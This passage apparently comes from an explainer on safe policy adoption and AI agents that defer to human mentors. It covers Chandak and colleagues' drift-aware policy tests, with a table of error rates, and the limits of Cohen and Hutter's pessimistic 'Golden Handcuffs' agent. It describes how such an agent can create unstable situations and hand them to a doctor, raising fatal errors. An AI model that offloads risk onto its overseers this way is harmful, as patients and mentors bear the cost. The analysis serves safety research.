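3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's future return and an upper bound on the current policy's, each with failure probability δ/2.
4. Adopt the candidate only if its lower bound is higher than the current policy's upper bound.

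Past data couldn't support any such forecast without some assumption about the trend. Limiting how fast the environment changes isn't enough, because with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a total change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities could move the expected return by as much as 9.9, out of a maximum of 100, from one episode to the next.

Chandak and colleagues therefore assume directly that each policy's return follows a smooth curve of a known type, plus independent noise. This rules out sudden jumps, such as when a robot breaks a part. The method also doesn't apply if the program's own actions cause the drift, such as when bacteria become resistant because the program prescribes an antibiotic too often. Even when the assumptions hold, their theorem guarantees the stated confidence only in the limit of unlimited data.

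The table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the existing one in a simulated recommendation system. The target was 5%.

| Method | No drift | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, then test | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Test that ignores drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that ignored drift did worst when the drift was slow. Fast drift made the returns vary so much that the test rarely found enough evidence to change the policy. Under slow drift, the returns varied less, and the test approved changes that it should have rejected, so a hospital can't assume that a gradual change is harmless.

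*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) reports that its method estimates and optimizes future returns better than earlier methods on synthetic and real data. Better forecasts would let more good policies pass, but any forecast must still assume that the future resembles the past in some way.

### When a precedent stops protecting

The protection against unprecedented events also weakens over time, because Cohen and Hutter's theorem stops covering an event once any mentor has caused it, even by mistake. A mentor who causes an event once in 10,000 decisions on average has a 63% chance of causing it within the first 10,000.

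A precedent also still counts after conditions change. Suppose a mentor prescribed an antibiotic safely for years before resistance spread. "Prescribing this antibiotic" has happened many times, so the theorem gives no protection against it. But "prescribing this antibiotic when most recent lab tests show resistance" is a different event, which may never have happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave that decision to the mentor, as long as a program could recognize the event within the theorem's limits. Each extra condition lengthens the event's description, so the agent needs to be more pessimistic to guard against it.

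In the earlier example of the Golden Handcuffs agent, the mentors had to be responsible for the first 36 occurrences of an event. Making the penalty L 1,000 times larger would raise that number to about 6,300. The performance bound would also take about 10^18 times as many steps to become informative.

### Taking over a situation the agent created

Mentors may also be less safe when they take over from an agent than when they work alone. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study whether mentors can avoid bad events when they start from situations created by other policies. Returning to the baseline after an experiment raises a similar problem.

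Suppose a doctor makes a fatal error in one of every 50 decisions about unstable patients, and in none about stable patients. When the doctor works alone, only one decision in 20,000 involves an unstable patient, so the overall rate is one fatal error per million decisions. Then suppose an agent handles most of the work but lets more patients become unstable. It hands 1% of all decisions to the doctor, all of them about unstable patients. The doctor is as skilled as before, but the overall rate rises to 200 fatal errors per million decisions.

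Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not rule this out, because the doctor takes the action that completes each fatal error. The agent makes the problem worse by asking for help when it is uncertain, because it then hands over the cases least like the mentor's usual work.

A handover can also end too soon. When the Golden Handcuffs agent defers for safety, the mentor acts for one step, and then the agent checks its predictions again. If they have improved enough, the agent resumes control, perhaps before the doctor has finished stabilizing the patient. A mentor who sees a larger problem can shut the agent down if the system allows it.

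To judge whether a mentor is safe enough, a hospital would need to know the mentor's error rate in the situations the agent hands over. Records of the mentor working alone may contain very few such situations.
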